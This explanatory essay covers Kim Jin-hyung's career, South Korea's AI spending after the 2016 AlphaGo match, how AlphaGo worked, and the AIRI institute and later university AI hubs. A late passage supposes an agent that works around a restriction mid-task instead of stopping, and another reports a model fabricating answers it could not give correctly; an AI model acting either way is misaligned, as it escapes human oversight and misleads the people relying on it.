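# Kim Jin-hyung, AlphaGo and South Korea's AI policy after 2016

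## Kim Jin-hyung and South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo in 2016

Kim Jin-hyung is a South Korean computer scientist who taught artificial intelligence for three decades at KAIST, a science and technology university. He was the first director of the government-backed Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi) and later headed AIRI, an AI research institute that large Korean companies set up in 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two days after the last game, the government promised to spend 1 trillion won on AI. Kim, who had by then worked in computing for more than forty years, took part in the policy that followed and also criticised it.

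### From KIST to SPRi

Kim started as a software developer at KIST, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, in 1973. Kim then earned a doctorate at UCLA under Judea Pearl, the computer scientist best known for Bayesian networks (diagrams that let a program reason with probabilities), and went on to do AI research at the laboratories of the American company Hughes. From 1985 to 2014 Kim ran the AI laboratory at KAIST, where about 100 people earned master's degrees and doctorates. These details come from a short biography in Kim's *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* (2026), slides on what universities are for in an age of very capable AI. Kim had given the biography to a chatbot as a prompt to get a better acrostic on the name "Kim Jin-hyung".

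According to the same biography, Kim worked on Bayesian networks, neural networks and pattern recognition, led the founding of a Korean AI research society in 1985 and became its first chair. It also credits Kim with helping to turn early Korean AI research towards computer processing of Korean script and language.

Kim's reasons for going into policy had more to do with software in general than with AI. In SPRi's *새로운 패러다임의 변화에 선제적으로 대응하길*, an interview for the institute's monthly magazine, Kim recalled that Korean buyers in the 1970s got software free with hardware. When young programmers later tried to sell it as a product, the whole country copied it illegally. Government bodies that commissioned a system often took the right to resell its source code as well as to use it. They also would not let developers work remotely and did not pay firms a proper price for existing software. Kim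 had urged students to start companies and then watched some of them leave the industry in misery. Those who went into games and internet portals did better, because piracy and government purchasing hurt them less.

That complaint led to the creation of SPRi. While the government was merging science, technology and communications into one ministry, Kim argued that the officials who wrote software policy needed a research body to support them. Officials were very reluctant to create another state research institute, so SPRi opened as an annex of an agency that carries out policy, an arrangement Kim still regretted years later. The merger took place in 2013, and Kim's next post was at AIRI, which opened in October 2016, so he directed SPRi between those dates.

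SPRi advised the government on buying software, cloud services and teaching people to program. Kim thought the cloud could solve several problems at once, including copying, because customers who rent a program running on the seller's servers have nothing to copy. For this reason, Kim tried to get the government to buy software as a service. Kim also takes credit for planning the software-centred universities, a programme begun in 2015 that pays selected universities to expand and reform software teaching. Kim promoted the slogan "software-centred society" and launched it at a ceremony with the president. In Kim's account of the institute, AI policy comes up only after AlphaGo.

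### The match and the announcement of 17 March

AlphaGo, a program that used trained neural networks to choose its moves, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Every game ended in a resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, on 13 March, and Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that it denied the program a clean sweep. On its Korean blog, Google credited Lee with 18 world titles and noted that sales of Go boards had jumped in South Korea.

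The mood in the country was less cheerful than those sales suggest. The Go correspondent of the JoongAng Ilbo, a national daily, told New Scientist that the night had been "very gloomy" and that many people drank, remarks the South China Morning Post repeated in *Now it's personal*. On 16 March the JoongAng Ilbo printed an editorial that the Korea JoongAng Daily ran in English as *The AlphaGo shock*. It blamed Korea's lag in AI on an industry built around hardware, especially memory chips, and on a government and companies that still dismissed software. Kim had made much the same complaint. The editorial's title became the usual Korean name for the public alarm after the match and the hasty policymaking that came with it. Maeng's *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (2018) studied the term as a buzzword, alongside "the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

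On 17 March 2016, President Park Geun-hye met officials and experts at the Blue House, then the presidential office. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* described the meeting as hastily arranged. Park said Korean society was "ironically lucky" because the AlphaGo shock had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late", a remark that Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* took from the journal Nature. The same day, the government said it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI by 2020 and support a research institute that six large companies had agreed to join. Park also announced a science and technology strategy council of about 20 members, which she would chair.

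Some of this was ready before the match ended. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, dated 15 March, describes a trade ministry meeting held the day before, with one game still to play. The ministry planned to raise its yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion. The science ministry had already decided to back the company-run institute, start flagship research projects and write a plan for an "intelligent information society". Gizmodo also reported that the institute was already being planned and that AlphaGo sped it up. The match probably changed the timing and prominence of the announcement more than its contents.

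The method was not new either. In *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, McFaul, Chahal and colleagues (2023) place the pledge in a tradition of state-led industrial policy dating from the five-year plan of 1962, in which the government picks a technology, funds it and pushes the big business groups to invest. Two academics objected to that approach within days. Lee Min-hwa, a professor at KAIST, told ETNews that challenge projects using open-source software would do more to develop the field than large government-led projects. A machine-learning professor, speaking anonymously to Nature, regretted that the money would go mostly to industry, which would make useful products but had little interest in research.

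### How much of the trillion won was new

The government was already on course to spend most of the trillion won. The evidence is in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a conference paper by Lee Dong-wook on how the government should prioritise the new spending. Lee was a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates and plans public research programmes. He first counted what the government already spent on "intelligent information technology", the official term in 2016 for AI together with the data, cloud and connected devices it relies on. The 2016 budget was 135.2 billion won.

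GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* described the pledge as covering the next five years. Five budget years ending in 2020 must start with 2016, and the government had already settled that year's budget before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. Subtracting the 135.2 billion won for 2016 from the 1 trillion won pledged leaves 864.8 billion for the other four years, or about 216 billion a year, which is 60% more than in 2016. This is a big increase, but far smaller than someone would have expected if they heard "1 trillion won" and assumed that Korea was starting from nothing.

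Even 60% is too high, because that figure was calculated as if the budget would have stayed flat without AlphaGo. Lee Dong-wook projected the 2016 spending forward and got a total of 744.1 billion won by 2020. The table compares that projection with the pledge and, for simplicity, spreads the government's remaining spending evenly across the years.

| Year | Lee Dong-wook's projection (billion won) | Pledge, spread evenly from 2017 (billion won) | Difference (billion won) |
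| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 135.2 | 135.2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 142.0 | 216.2 | 74.2 |
| 2018 | 145.4 | 216.2 | 70.8 |
| 2019 | 155.1 | 216.2 | 61.1 |
| 2020 | 166.4 | 216.2 | 49.8 |
| Total | 744.1 | 1,000 | 255.9 |

So about three quarters of the trillion won would have gone to the field anyway. Lee Dong-wook rounds the rest to 260 billion won. Writing seven years later, McFaul and colleagues still give the headline figure, $863 million, and do not mention the existing budget.

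The estimate depends on what counts as AI. Lee Dong-wook's 135.2 billion includes 47.6 billion for brain science and brain engineering, more than a third of the total. If officials meant the trillion for a narrower field, more of it was new. But Lee was comparing the pledge with spending under the government's own heading, and had reason to get the comparison right because the paper was meant to advise on how to use whatever was left over.

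The breakdown also shows why even 260 billion won could have made a difference. Machine learning, the branch of AI to which AlphaGo belongs, had 2.9 billion won in the 2016 budget, about 2% of the total, and was projected to receive 18.9 billion over the five years. Experts whom Lee Dong-wook asked to compare the core technologies in pairs ranked machine learning the most important. The new money was more than thirteen times its projected funding, and the paper recommended concentrating it on machine learning, chips modelled on the brain and what Korean planners called "convergence intelligence". Manufacturing and robots similarly ranked first among the uses of AI but had 8.4% of the budget, while medicine had 37.5%.

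South Korea had already been funding ambitious AI research for some years. In 2013 the science ministry and 26 research organisations began Exobrain, a project to build software that could compete with people in a quiz, as IBM's Watson had done on American television in 2011. ScienceTimes (2013) gave its budget as 107 billion won up to 2023, including 80 billion from the state. It is unclear whether officials later counted Exobrain towards the trillion-won pledge, but the project was scheduled to run throughout the pledge period.

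### The August project

On 10 August 2016, the strategy council that Park had announced in March chose nine national research projects. Five were meant to produce new industries: AI, self-driving cars, virtual reality, light materials and smart cities. The other four, including controlling fine dust and developing new drugs, were meant to improve the quality of life. Lee Dong-wook puts the AI project at 768 billion won.

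Press reports differed on the cost of the whole package. The Korea Times (2016) put it at 2.2 trillion won of government and private money over ten years, while Netmanias' *South Korea to invest $1.46 billion (KRW 1.6 trillion)* (2016) put it at 1.6 trillion won. The lower figure most likely leaves out companies' planned contributions. AI accounted for at least a third of the package by either figure.

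The 768 billion won cannot simply be added to the trillion from March to show that the government promised nearly 1.8 trillion won for AI. The March pledge ran to 2020, the August projects apparently for ten years, and some of the August money may have been private. Lee Dong-wook mentions both announcements without saying whether one includes the other. However, the paper came out after August and still put the extra money at about 260 billion won, based on the trillion alone. If the AI project had been a separate commitment of public funds, there should have been much more to distribute. So the August project was probably, at least in part, a way of spending what the government had promised in March.

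If so, it would have used up the new money quickly. Spread evenly over ten years, 768 billion won is about 77 billion a year, or some 307 billion between 2017 and 2020, more than the 256 billion the pledge added. The difference would have had to come from companies or from research the government was already funding. Lee Dong-wook reports that after the announcements, ministries and companies competed fiercely for the grants, and some of them just relabelled existing projects as AI.

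In May 2016 a committee under the prime minister added the intelligent information industry to the national technology strategy, and ETNews reported that officials wanted AI in use at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* noted that the science ministry had also promised a broader strategy on AI's social and economic effects. A timeline in SPRi's February 2017 slides dates that strategy to December, two months after AIRI opened.

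Kim recalled in the interview for SPRi's magazine that several state research institutes competed for control of AI policy after AlphaGo. They had also come to see that software mattered, and they moved into software policy. This left SPRi, which Kim had founded to work on software policy, in a much weaker position.

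## How Kim explained AlphaGo and what AI can do

Kim wrote three columns about AlphaGo in March 2016, and SPRi reprinted them in its monthly magazine alongside pieces by its researchers. The first appeared in the newspaper Digital Times on 6 March, three days before the match, and again in the magazine's March issue (*월간 SW 중심사회*, 2016). Kim had mostly dodged reporters' questions about who would win. As a beginner at Go, Kim could not judge Lee Sedol's strength, and Kim understood AlphaGo's design but not how well it played. Kim was sure only that if AlphaGo lost this time, it would win the next, because time was not on the human side.

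In a column dated 22 March, a week after the last game, and published in the magazine's April issue, Kim called the result a victory for humanity because people had made AlphaGo. Kim had spent years telling Koreans that software mattered and was delighted that the whole country had now learned this from a program. Kim was even glad that AlphaGo lost the fourth game, since a clean sweep would have left people with blind faith in AI.

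Kim was impressed that AlphaGo had learned to play. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions by rules that people had written, whereas AlphaGo learned from games that people had played and from games against itself. Kim thought it was a historic event that people had worked out how to write programs that learn, but in slides on machine learning from the same month, Kim described AlphaGo as the product of 70 years of gradual progress in AI.

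### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go has too many possible games for a program to play out every sequence of moves to the end and pick a move that leads to a win. A player has about 250 moves to choose from and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives 250^150, or roughly 10^360, possible games. Kim Seok-won, a researcher at SPRi, used this figure in a talk on AlphaGo's design on 24 March. For chess, the usual estimate is 35^80, or about 10^124.

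Kim Jin-hyung's column gives the number of possible Go positions, 10^170, which is much smaller than the number of possible games. Each of the 361 points on the board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements, and the rules allow about one in a hundred of them. There are far more games than positions because players can reach the same position through many different sequences of moves. Even so, there are too many positions for a computer to check. At a billion billion positions a second, it would need 10^152 seconds.

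Go programs therefore have to sample. From 2006 the best of them used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more than others and estimates their value by playing many games to the end. By Kim's account, this got them to about the fifth amateur dan, the level of a strong club player. AlphaGo kept the method and added neural networks. As Kim Seok-won's slides explain, it repeated four steps:

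1. From the current position, it followed the most promising moves until it reached the edge of what it had explored.
2. If it had already reached that point 40 times, it added the next possible moves to the tree.
3. It estimated who would win from there. Half of the estimate came from a neural network and half from playing the game out with a fast, crude method.
4. It used the estimate to update the score of every move on the path.

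A move's score combined the average result of all the searches that had gone through it with a bonus for moves that a strong human would be likely to play. The bonus shrank each time the program tried the move, so AlphaGo relied at first on its prediction of human play and then increasingly on its own search results. Kim Seok-won guessed that it ran 100,000 to 200,000 of these searches in 30 seconds. After searching, it played the move it had tried most often.

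The human taste came from the "policy network", which DeepMind trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. The network predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, according to *AlphaGo의 인공지능*, an SPRi report from before the match by Kim Seok-won, An Seong-won and Chu Hyeong-seok (2016). DeepMind then had versions of the network play each other and adjusted them to favour the moves that had led to wins. After about 1.3 million games, the new network beat the original 80% of the time.

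Kim Jin-hyung's account is wrong about the "value network", which estimated who was winning. Kim wrote that it learned from the 160,000 human games, and repeated this in 2019. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo's own networks had played. Positions from the same game are nearly alike and share the same result, so a network trained on many of them can memorise the result instead of learning to judge the board. Kim did list self-play as a separate kind of learning, and said that it taught AlphaGo about positions no human had ever reached. But the column does not connect self-play to the value network, so it makes AlphaGo's judgement look more dependent on human games than it was.

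Kim Jin-hyung also credited learning for AlphaGo's improvement since the previous autumn, when it beat the European champion Fan Hui. Kim Seok-won was warier of the word "learning", because people had told AlphaGo to train, chosen its data, designed its networks and kept intervening along the way. He also noted that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said most of the effort before the Lee match went into improving the algorithm.

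### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. Kim compared the two programs in slides from April 2019, made for a talk on SPRi's role in the age of AI. Chu (2018), in *AlphaGo Zero의 인공지능 알고리즘*, goes through DeepMind's paper in more detail. The main differences were these:

| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- |
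| Human games used in training | about 160,000 | none |
| Description of the board | 48 features | black and white stones |
| Neural networks | separate ones for moves and for who is winning | one for both |
| Fast playouts to the end of the game | yes | no |
| Hardware during play | up to 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips | 4 of Google's own AI chips |

AlphaGo Zero started with a random network and played itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 searches, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's move and the winner of the game. Each improvement in the network then improved the next search.

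According to Kim's slide, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo in four days and won every game against it. Chu gives three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. The perfect record must be against the version that played Lee Sedol, because even after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero lost 11 of 100 games to AlphaGo Master, a stronger 2017 version. Kim also credits AlphaGo Zero with mastering chess and shogi (Japanese chess) within hours, but that was AlphaZero, a more general program that DeepMind presented two months later. Kim writes that AlphaGo Zero started "without machine learning", but this should be without human games, since it trained a neural network throughout.

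These slips are small, and Kim is right on his main point that the program did better without human examples. Master used much the same method but began from human games, so Chu suspects that thousands of years of Go wisdom had biased the earlier versions, but admits that nobody could really explain the improvement.

In 2016 Kim described machine learning as learning from data. AlphaGo Zero later generated its own data by playing against itself. This was possible only because Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play any number of games and determine who won each one, whereas a hospital cannot generate correct diagnoses this way.

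### AI as software

In his 2019 slides, Kim defines the essence of AI as automating decisions by algorithm. A computer takes in data about the world, processes it with an algorithm (a sequence of instructions), and produces an action. People can write the algorithm by hand, or a machine can learn it from data or improve it by trial and error. Kim treats "understanding", "reasoning" and even "creation" as human words for computation. He describes software as coded knowledge and experience, which people call AI when it does a job as well as a person.

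A country therefore needs a strong software base to do well in AI, as Kim writes in a slide heading. He adds that the United States is a software power. He also cites the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that companies struggled to turn AI into finished software.

AlphaGo is good evidence for this view. An Seong-won pointed out in the magazine's March issue that none of its main techniques was new and that Google ran it on ordinary commercial machines linked together. Google's contribution was the way it combined the techniques. Most of AlphaGo's improvement over earlier programs came from better software. The version on a single machine, with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The largest version had 22 times as many graphics chips but won only 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

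That comparison covers only the hardware AlphaGo used while playing. Training took far more. By Chu's figures, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games would take more than 12 years to play one after another, at 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once to finish in three days. Kim Seok-won and colleagues wrote before the match that few organisations in the world could have built AlphaGo even with the same idea. An compared algorithms to seeds and computers to soil, and noted that the government planned to spend 7 billion won by 2019 on computing for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

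Kim knew that hardware mattered, and the 2019 slides list computing power, data and algorithms as the three drivers of AI. But Kim also praises open-source software in them, because it lets anyone start from the best existing technology. If that is true, a country with weak software can borrow algorithms, but it still needs data centres and the money to run them. Kim argues that data becomes more valuable as algorithms become free, but doesn't extend this argument to computing or capital. Engineers still have to adapt borrowed code, so a software base is necessary but not sufficient.

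Kim again plays down the cost of computing in the 2026 slides. Kim grants that training a model and building servers are expensive, but says that using them more afterwards costs nothing extra. But every answer uses electricity and processor time, and an AI system that works on a task for hours uses a lot of both.

### Jobs

In the column written before the match, Kim imagined four ways of working with machines. AI could take over simple jobs completely, people and machines could divide a job into parts, a tired person could hand over the rest of a job, or a machine could help someone do what no one could do alone. Kim liked the last best because the human stays in charge. Kim expected inequality to grow but thought higher productivity would give everyone food, clothing and housing.

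Kim was gloomier in the third column, dated 30 March and reprinted in the magazine's May issue. Kim wrote that computers had mostly replaced routine middle-class work and that AI now threatened well-paid jobs such as accounting and journalism. Kim expected new jobs in science, technology, the arts and sport, but fewer than AI would destroy. Kim's evidence included a forecast by the research firm Gartner that three million workers would have an AI boss by 2018. Kim showed the forecast again in April 2019, without noting on the slide whether it had come true.

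The 2019 slides also cite a survey, published in 2017, in which about 350 AI experts estimated when machines would outperform people at various tasks. Their estimates were 2024 for translation, 2026 for school essays, 2027 for driving trucks and writing hit songs, 2049 for writing bestselling novels and 2053 for surgery. The latest estimate was 2103, for AI research.

The essay forecast was, if anything, too cautious. In March 2026 Kim told an audience at KAIST that students were handing in essays, papers and code copied from AI. The experts seem to have assumed that their own work would be the hardest to automate, and their date for AI research, 2103, now looks decades too late. Kim's lecture describes systems from 2024 and 2025 that search the literature, form hypotheses, propose experiments and write papers, though that is not yet the whole of a researcher's job.

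### Risk, war and who decides

In March 2016, Kim told readers not to worry about AI taking over. Kim said AI could learn and imitate human intelligence when told to, but had no will and set itself no goals, and compared it to a loyal servant who keeps getting cleverer. Kim agreed that people should watch where AI was going, since it could be dangerous, but opposed any attempt to stop or slow research. Kim saw AI as a tool that could do good or harm depending on the people using it.

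A machine can be dangerous without a will of its own, contrary to what this argument assumes. It can do harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it, if it uses a method that nobody wanted. Kim came close to this problem eight days later in the third column, which asks, without answering, whether AI should judge and act without human intervention even when it diagnoses better than doctors, and whether robots may kill in war.

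By 2019 Kim had a longer list of questions about AI: is it fair, interpretable, robust, safe, properly managed, legal and ethical? Kim then asked whether the solution was "Man in the Loop", meaning that a person checks or approves what the machine does. Kim again left the question open on the slide.

In the 2026 lecture, Kim says AI is no longer just a tool and describes three stages. The first is the tool, which carries out particular tasks on command. The second is the agent, which receives a goal and plans and carries out the steps itself, so people become managers who have to decide how much authority to give it. The third is the companion, an AI at least as capable as people, which would end human labour as we know it.

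Kim also devotes several slides to chatbots' false answers. In May 2023, Google's Bard wrote that Kim had died the previous December. ChatGPT answered that 3.11 was larger than 3.9 and wrote a short program to compare them. When the program correctly returned 3.9, ChatGPT suggested checking the code. Kim thinks such errors will never disappear, because a language model compresses a huge amount of knowledge into a limited number of parameters, picks likely words and cannot check facts. Kim recommends that users manage the errors by giving the model documents to search, having several models check each other and having a model verify its own drafts.

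Kim's own figures suggest that developers have more control than this implies. On a test of specialist knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but it gave made-up answers to 88% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 refused to answer such questions, so its rate was 0%. Kim took these numbers from a web compilation with Gemini's help, so they are only a rough guide. A model can avoid false answers by answering less often, and its developer partly decides how often it should guess.

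The question of authority matters most in war. Kim told the KAIST audience that the US government had banned Anthropic's Claude from federal agencies because the company would not drop its rules against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet Claude was reportedly used in the fighting in Iran in February 2026 to combine intelligence and support decisions about targets. OpenAI agreed to work with the military on condition that humans make the decisions. Kim presented this as a clash between ethics and security and did not take a side, but he concluded that AI had moved beyond an assisting role and was now helping to design and carry out operations.

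That is hard to reconcile with Kim's claim in the same lecture that AI offers options but cannot decide. That claim also contradicts Kim's 2019 definition, under which AI automates decisions. AlphaGo decided where to play, and an agent that plans and carries out its own steps makes decisions all the time. Kim's claim makes more sense as a rule about responsibility. Kim says people should step back from doing the work and instead decide and answer for the result.

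Agents make that rule harder to follow. An agent that runs into a restriction during a task may work around it instead of stopping. Nobody chose that step, and the person responsible may find out too late to decide anything. Approving every step in advance would prevent this, but would lose much of the time that delegating was meant to save. Kim warns against trusting AI-written research reports too much and says that final responsibility lies with the human who makes the decision. A person can check a report before acting on it, but an agent may act before anyone checks. People therefore have to make many of the decisions beforehand, when they settle what the agent is allowed to do.

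## AIRI, the research institute that Kim led

AIRI belonged to large companies, but the government was to pay for its main research projects. Six companies had agreed to join by 17 March 2016, when the government announced its AI spending. By May there were seven: Samsung, LG, SK Telecom, KT, Naver, Hyundai Motor and Hanwha Life, an insurer. The list comes from a notice in which Wisconsin's economic development agency told local firms about possible Korean partners (WEDC, 2016). The founders chose a site in Pangyo, a technology park in Seongnam, just south of Seoul.

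### Who paid for what

English-language accounts differed on how AIRI was founded and funded. Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, a blog post, quotes an early version of Nature's report, which called the institute a "public–private research centre" and counted its founding as part of the trillion won. According to GovInsider, however, the science ministry said that the companies would set up the institute first and the government would then support its core research projects. WEDC's notice likewise has the companies investing in the institute and the state paying for research. The accounts are consistent if "public–private" refers to AIRI's funding rather than its ownership, since the companies owned it and the state was going to be its main customer.

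The institute's total budget is harder to determine because WEDC's notice does not include the companies' payments. It puts the government's contribution at $150 million over three years, for the institute's "flagship projects". At the notice's exchange rate of one trillion won to one billion dollars, that is 150 billion won, or 50 billion a year. The yearly amount is more than a third of what the government was spending on the entire field in 2016.

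The $150 million figure looks even stranger next to Lee Dong-wook's projection of existing spending. If the government spread its pledge evenly, it added about 206 billion won between 2017 and 2019, and AIRI alone would have taken nearly three quarters of that. Officials probably did not intend to give so much to an institute that had not yet opened. In March, ETNews had listed the institute and the flagship projects as separate items in the science ministry's plans. The $150 million was therefore more likely the budget for flagship projects in general, and AIRI was expected to win or receive a share. It is unclear how much AIRI eventually got.

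The research plan divided AI by human ability into five headings: linguistic, visual, spatial, emotional and creative intelligence. AIRI would write software for each and build up the data it needed. Lee Dong-wook's classification of AI also includes language and vision, but treats machine learning as a separate core technology. The two lists do not contradict each other, because AIRI would have needed machine learning under all five headings. But a plan organised by ability could easily have produced five separate projects with little in common.

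### The case for a company-owned institute

Officials were reluctant to create another state institute, as Kim had found with SPRi, and a company-owned institute avoided that problem. It could also start from what companies wanted to build, and its owners had customers, products and data, which university laboratories mostly lacked.

It made most sense for the companies to share data. A phone maker, a search company and an insurer all need software that handles Korean, and foreign companies had less reason to collect Korean text and speech. Sharing one collection would save seven companies from each paying to build the same one.

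Some of AIRI's owners were rivals. Samsung and LG both made phones and televisions, and SK Telecom and KT competed for the same subscribers. Rivals will share research that gives none of them an advantage, such as basic tools and data, but each has good reason to keep anything close to a product in its own laboratory. So AIRI was likely to get the work that its owners needed but cared about least, unless it got better work from the state's contracts.

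Those contracts also raise the question of who would benefit. Public money for a company-owned institute is much easier to defend if anyone can use the results than if the seven owners get them first or keep them, since Samsung, for example, did not need a subsidy to do its own research. Publishing the software and data openly would have largely settled this question, and would have suited Kim, an admirer of open-source software.

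### Objections

The anonymous professor who complained to Nature that the money would go mostly to industry had a point about training specialists as well as about research. Kim's April 2019 slides cite a count by Element AI, a Canadian company, of only 168 leading AI specialists in South Korea. A broader Chinese count found 2,664, or 1.3% of the world's total, and SPRi estimated that the country was 10,000 AI workers short. Researchers at a university also train students, while those at a company institute only do research and may well have been hired away from a university. When specialists are this scarce, funding another employer raises salaries before it produces much more research.

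Behind the Black was harsher, calling the approach "crony capitalistic" and raising the possibility that it would end as a jobs programme for politicians. The post offers no evidence about AIRI, which did not exist when it was written.

Critics in South Korea also charged that the state had pressed the companies to join and that AIRI would get research contracts without having to compete for them. The institute came up in the National Assembly in autumn 2016, when Koreans learned that President Park's office had pressed big companies to donate to two foundations linked to her friend Choi Soon-sil. The Assembly impeached Park in December. AIRI was bound to look suspicious because the government had promoted it and some of the same business groups had paid for it.

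The scandal does not prove that officials treated AIRI's founders the same way. The government had been planning the institute before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and the companies had a plausible commercial reason to join, because the ministry was offering to fund research at an institute they would own. But the same companies may also have found the offer hard to refuse. Telecoms operators, carmakers and insurers all depend on regulators, and a company that stayed out would have had to explain itself to a president who had just made AI a national priority.

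The charge about competition is stronger, because the published timetable supports it. The ministry promised in March to fund the institute's core projects, but AIRI did not open until October. When officials made the promise, they could not have compared AIRI's researchers or proposals with those of a university or a state laboratory. They could still have held a competition before signing each contract, but the promise would have made it awkward for AIRI to lose.

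Promising the money early had some justification. A new institute has no record and would probably lose an open competition to established laboratories, and good researchers will not join if the funding may disappear after a year. But these reasons support a start-up grant with a fixed end, not reserving the main projects for the institute. AI grants were in high demand that year, so the government had other applicants.

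### AIRI under Kim

In February 2017, Gong Yeong-il (2017) listed AIRI and the government's strategy for an intelligent information society among the main Korean developments in the year since the match, in *국내외 AI 정책 방향과 시사점*, slides for SPRi. The slides already use the abbreviation AIRI, which fits "AI research institute" much better than the institute's original name. The Korean name later came to match the abbreviation. In April 2019 Kim gave his title as head of the "Artificial Intelligence Research Institute", without the phrase "intelligent information technology" that officials had favoured in 2016.

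Meanwhile, most of AIRI's founders were building up AI research outside the institute. LG Electronics opened its own AI laboratory in June 2017, the South China Morning Post reported. Hyundai Motor teamed up with Kakao, the country's biggest messaging company, which was not a founder. SK Telecom worked with Seoul National University on teaching students AI theory, and Naver held an event in Silicon Valley to meet potential recruits.

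Kim noted on a 2019 slide that Korean companies were setting up research centres abroad. He named three of AIRI's founders: Samsung, with 1,000 AI staff and centres in six countries; Naver, with a laboratory in Europe; and LG, with one in Canada. By the broader of two counts on the same slide, 1,000 people would be more than a third of all the AI specialists in South Korea, so Samsung could hardly have hired them all at home.

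Within three years, five of the seven founders had put effort into other AI projects. They had not necessarily given up on AIRI, since a company can want a shared laboratory as well as its own, and it often needs in-house experts to make any use of shared research. The other projects may show that rivals kept their most valuable work to themselves, but they also fit the critics' suspicion that some founders had joined mainly to please the government, and the companies' behaviour cannot settle which explanation is right.

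Kim was still head of AIRI in April 2019. By October he was listed at Chung-Ang University in Seoul, so he probably left the institute in between, less than three years after it opened. It is unclear why he left, what the institute's research had produced by then, or what happened to the institute afterwards.

### Universities take the lead

In 2021 the science ministry chose a consortium led by Korea University, a private university in Seoul, to run its new AI Innovation Hub. Cha reported in *Korea University Consortium to Execute AI Innovation Hub Project* that the ministry had promised the consortium 44.5 billion won. The consortium had 215 members, including 57 universities, 119 companies and 18 research institutes. It also planned to work with 31 universities abroad, including MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

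The hub started work in November 2021. According to Asia Economy's *National AI Capability Consolidation*, 11 other Korean universities joined Korea University in the research, and the ministry wanted to link computing power and other infrastructure that the government and companies already had. The corporate members included Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, Naver and the three big telecoms operators, including SK Telecom and KT. At least six of AIRI's seven founders were therefore involved again, this time as participants in a university's project rather than as owners.

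The funding was small for 215 members. An equal split would have given each about 207 million won, which might pay for a few junior researchers for a year. Even if the 12 leading universities had kept everything, each would have had 3.7 billion won. The hub makes more sense as a way to connect laboratories that already had funding than as a replacement for a research institute.

In 2024 the ministry selected four of the 12 universities from the earlier programme to run a national AI research hub: KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University and POSTECH, a science and technology university in Pohang. Asia Economy's *AI G3 Leap* put the investment at 36 billion won.

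The Korea Times' *Korea opens nat'l AI research lab to boost AI competitiveness* (2024) gave a much larger figure, "a combined 94.6 billion won" by 2028, and attributed all of it to the government. The word "combined" suggests that the total includes more than the ministry's grant to the consortium. The city of Seoul may have contributed some of the difference. The hub opened on 28 October 2024 in a city-backed AI centre in the Yangjae district, as Asia Economy's *Opening of Yangjae 'National AI Research Hub'* reported, and the mayor promised the city's full support.

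| | AIRI | AI Innovation Hub | National AI research hub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Began | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 |
| In charge | seven companies, with Kim Jin-hyung as head | Korea University | KAIST, with Kim Ki-eung as head |
| Others taking part | none named at the founding | 11 partner universities and about 200 other members | Korea University, Yonsei, POSTECH |
| Public money | project funding, perhaps part of $150 million | 44.5 billion won | 36 billion won, or up to 94.6 billion by the wider count |
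| Emphasis | data and software | pooled computing and research | joint research with foreign laboratories |

Universities got the leading role that the professor in Nature had wanted for them, and both consortia went through a selection before they received their money. This formally addresses the complaint about AIRI's contracts, though how competitive a selection is depends on the other bids. However, companies have less reason to contribute data, engineers or computing time to a university-led consortium in which they own no stake, and universities have little computing time of their own to offer. The 2021 hub linked existing machines to address this shortage, but it could not oblige Samsung or Naver to give researchers priority over their own products.

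The emphasis also changed. AIRI's founders planned to collect data, the 2021 hub was meant to pool computing power, and the 2024 hub focuses mainly on international research. Asia Economy reported that one of the two keynote speakers at the 2024 hub's opening was Pascal Poupart, a professor at the University of Waterloo who also works at Canada's Vector Institute. Bringing foreign researchers to Seoul is a reasonable response to the shortage of specialists, and it is cheaper than opening laboratories abroad, as Samsung did.

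The 2024 hub was still active in late 2026. It holds two public events a year, a symposium in July and an open-laboratory showcase, held on 6 October in 2026. In the newspaper column *연구가 깊어지는 곳에 인재가 모인다* ("Talent gathers where research deepens"), Kim Ki-eung (2026) describes the showcase as a way to open the hub's accumulated research to everyone. AIRI's owners had no obvious reason to open up its research in this way. But a showcase is weak evidence of good research, and the better test of the hub will be whether other laboratories use its work and whether the people it trains stay in South Korea.

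## What Kim thinks Korea's AI policy got right and wrong

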